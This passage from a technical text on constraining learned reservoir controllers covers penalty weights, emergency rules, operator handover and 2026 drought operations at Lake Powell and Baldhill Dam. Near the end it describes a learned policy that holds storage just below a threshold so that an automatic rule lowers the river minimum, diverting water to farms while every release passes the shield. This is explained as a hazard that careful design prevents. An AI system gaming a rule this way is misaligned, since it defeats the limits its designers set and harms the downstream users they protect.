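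A large enough penalty preserves the hard limits on every day when the controller can meet them all. In every such state, the weight must exceed the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the most that the rest of the objective can gain per unit of violation. For the river, the worst case is a proposal of 0, where the slope of $(a-u)^2$ at a release of 1 is 2, so $\rho_r$ must be above 2. For dead storage, the worst case is a proposal of 8 when only 1 is available, where the slope is 14, so $\rho_d$ must be above 14. With these weights, the program gives exactly the same release as projection. With $\rho_r = 1$, a proposal of 0.2 would lead to a release of 0.7 even when the reservoir is full.

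The designer can calculate these weights because the objective here is only the distance from the proposal, whereas in training it was the uncertain future value of water. A squared penalty would again leave a small violation.

When the limits conflict, the one with the larger weight takes priority. On the day with 0.5 available, weights of 100 for the river and 20 for dead storage give a release of 1, and swapping the weights gives a release of 0.5. With equal weights, every release from 0.5 to 1 has the same total penalty, so the policy's proposal determines the release, which is what the designer added the limits to prevent.

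If the program plans several days ahead, the form of the penalty also affects how it spreads a shortage over those days. In the drier drought, the reservoir can supply 48 units over the 60 days, but the law requires 60. The controller can release 1 a day for 45 days and then 0.2 a day for 15, or 0.8 a day throughout. Both plans fall short by 12 units, so an unsquared penalty is the same for both. A squared penalty is four times as high for the first plan (9.6 against 2.4), so minimizing it spreads the shortage evenly. With a small squared term added to an unsquared penalty, the controller meets the hard limits when it can and spreads the shortage when it cannot.

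Spreading the shortage may be better for the river, but it breaks the law on the first day, when the reservoir still has plenty of water for the full release. If heavy rain comes after 30 days, the river will have received 6 units less than the reservoir could have supplied. Choosing a penalty weight is an odd way to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Emergency rules and handover

An emergency rule settles it in advance. For example, the river authority could agree that the minimum drops to 0.8 when the shield finds no safe release in a drought. At an inflow of 0.2, a 60-day drought then requires a starting storage of

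$$10 + 60\,(0.8 - 0.2) = 46$$

which is exactly what the reservoir has. The shield can switch to a second safe action set, worked out for the lower minimum, and guarantee that minimum for the whole drought. Farmers and fishers downstream also know what to expect. The rule covers only the emergencies that its designers thought of, and it needs a fallback of its own in case the inflow drops below 0.2.

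Water managers use such rules. In August 2026, the Lake of the Woods Control Board reduced the lake's outflow from 200 to 150 cubic metres per second, following a strategy meant to keep the lake above 322.70 metres until the end of September. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Corps of Engineers announces drought operations for ACF* that falling reservoirs triggered drought operations in November on a river system that flows into Florida.

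The last resort is to hand the decision to an operator who has the authority to make it. This doesn't guarantee that the river or the lake will stay within its limits, and it works only if the operator responds in time. Until then, the controller uses its default release.

Delay also reduces how much water the controller can release later. If the operator of the drought-stricken reservoir takes ten days to decide and the controller releases 1 a day in the meantime, the highest daily release it can sustain for the rest of the drought falls from 0.8 to 0.76. If the operator takes 30 days, it falls to 0.6. The alarm should therefore go off as soon as the safe action set is empty, even if the feasible set is not.

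### Lake Powell in 2026

Colorado River managers faced such a conflict in 2026. Officials made the decisions using forecasts and a conventional simulation model, and no learned controller ran the dam.

Glen Canyon Dam holds back Lake Powell and releases water downstream to Lake Mead. In its *2026 Annual Operating Plan for Colorado River Reservoirs* (2025), the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, planned to release 7.48 million acre-feet (about 9.2 cubic kilometres) in the water year from October 2025 to September 2026. It noted that the release might have to be smaller.

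The rule for reducing the release was already two years old. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Record of Decision for Near-term Colorado River Operations* (2024) requires the Secretary of the Interior to start planning a cut if a pessimistic projection puts the lake below 3,500 feet within the next 12 months. The cut could reduce the year's release to no less than 6.0 million acre-feet, although the Secretary reserved the right to depart from the rules to protect the river system. The Bureau's *2026 Drought Response Operations Plan* (2026) explains that, for the first year, the pessimistic projection assumes an inflow at the 10th percentile of the forecasts.

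The conflicting limit was a lake level of 3,490 feet. Below that level the turbines cannot run, and all the water has to pass through lower outlets that the Bureau of Reclamation considers risky to rely on for long periods. These outlets also carry less water as the lake falls. In an engineering memo, the bureau (2024) set the maximum flow through each outlet at 3,185 cubic feet per second at 3,490 feet, 2,200 at 3,420 feet and zero at 3,390 feet. Releasing too much water in one year could therefore make it impossible to release enough in a later year.

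The forecasts worsened quickly. In February, the most probable projection showed the lake reaching 3,490 feet in December, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Spring Runoff Projections for Colorado River Basin Worsen* (2026). By April, after the lowest snowpack on record, the pessimistic forecast of the year's inflow was 2.78 million acre-feet, which was 29% of average and one of the lowest on record. The bureau warned in *Reclamation Acts to Protect Colorado River System During Historic Drought* (2026) that the lake could now fall below 3,490 feet by August.

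In the same announcement, the bureau said it would cut the year's release by about 20%, from 7.48 to 6.0 million acre-feet. It would also send between 660,000 and 1 million acre-feet down from Flaming Gorge, an upstream reservoir, by April 2027. The bureau expected the two measures together to add about 54 feet to Lake Powell's level and bring it to at least 3,500 feet by that month.

The bureau's June study, reprinted in Coyote Gulch's *Reclamation* (2026), confirms that the cut to 6.0 million went ahead. Even so, Lake Powell ended September only 28 feet above the level at which generation stops, according to Trapnell. The bureau expected that protecting Lake Powell would lower Flaming Gorge by about 35 feet, and it warned that Lake Mead would fall faster, which could reduce Hoover Dam's generating capacity by up to another 40%.

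The Secretary could cut the release under the 2024 decision, but the water from Flaming Gorge was sent under a separate agreement with the upstream states, which approved the transfer on April 23, according to ENR (2026). If the lake had been in imminent danger of falling below a target of 3,525 feet, the federal government could also have sent the water under its own emergency powers.

The two-year plan that followed in August sets an emergency rule and provides for consultation if the rule isn't enough. Under the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the provisional release is 7.0 million acre-feet in a year that starts with Lake Powell below 3,540 feet. If releasing that much would lower the lake below 3,510 feet, the bureau can reduce the release to 6.0 million and draw on the upstream reservoirs. If the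 lake is still heading below 3,500 feet, the Secretary consults the states and tribes about what else to do, and the lowest release under consideration is 5.0 million. A much older objective is to release at least 8.23 million every year, which the department concedes may not be possible. The bureau expects to release between 6.0 and 7.0 million in the water year that began in October 2026 and will settle the figure in April, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

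### Baldhill Dam

In September 2026, the US Army Corps of Engineers cut the release from the far smaller Baldhill Dam in North Dakota from about 80 to 50 cubic feet per second, because of dry weather and reduced flow from the Devils Lake outlet. Selvig (2026) reported in *Dry conditions prompt water flow cut at Baldhill Dam* that further cuts might follow, but the managers expected the release to stay above 20 cubic feet per second.

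The managers expected to release 20, but that figure is not a binding minimum. The dam's minimum release was 13 during an earlier drought, according to News Dakota. If that minimum still applies, a designer who set 20 as a hard limit could leave the controller with no permitted action on a day when the Corps would release 15.

### Writing the limit as a rule

A single number could not have described the minimum annual release from Lake Powell. A controller with a fixed minimum of 7.48 million acre-feet would have kept drawing the lake down towards 3,490 feet or reported that it had no solution. With a minimum of 6.0 million, it could have withheld water in years without an emergency.

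The specification therefore has to include the rule for changing the limit. For the example reservoir, the rule might set the minimum release at 1 and allow the river authority to lower it to 0.8 if the shield finds no safe release in a drought. Until the authority lowered it, the controller would release exactly 1. The minimum would return to 1 when storage could supply that amount for the rest of the drought. The program should read the current minimum from a setting that only the authority can change.

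If the minimum changes automatically instead, the policy may learn to trigger the change. Suppose the minimum drops to 0.5 whenever storage is below 20, and the policy is rewarded for delivering water to farms. The policy can draw the lake down to just below 20, keep it there, and give the farms an extra 0.5 a day that would otherwise go to the river. Every release obeys the rule, so a shield built on that rule would not block any of them. The Lake Como simulator has a similar rule, with a minimum release that becomes zero at very low levels, although its reward also penalises a low lake. The designer can prevent this by tying the change to the inflow, which the policy cannot influence, or by requiring approval from someone who can find out why the lake is low.

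The condition for ending the emergency needs as much care. In a drought with an inflow of 0.2, if the minimum went back to 1 as soon as storage reached 20, the reservoir could supply it for only 12 days. The Colorado agreement has a similar problem, because Flaming Gorge must eventually recover the water it sent to Lake Powell, but the Bureau of Reclamation and its partners expect no recovery before their plan ends in April 2027.
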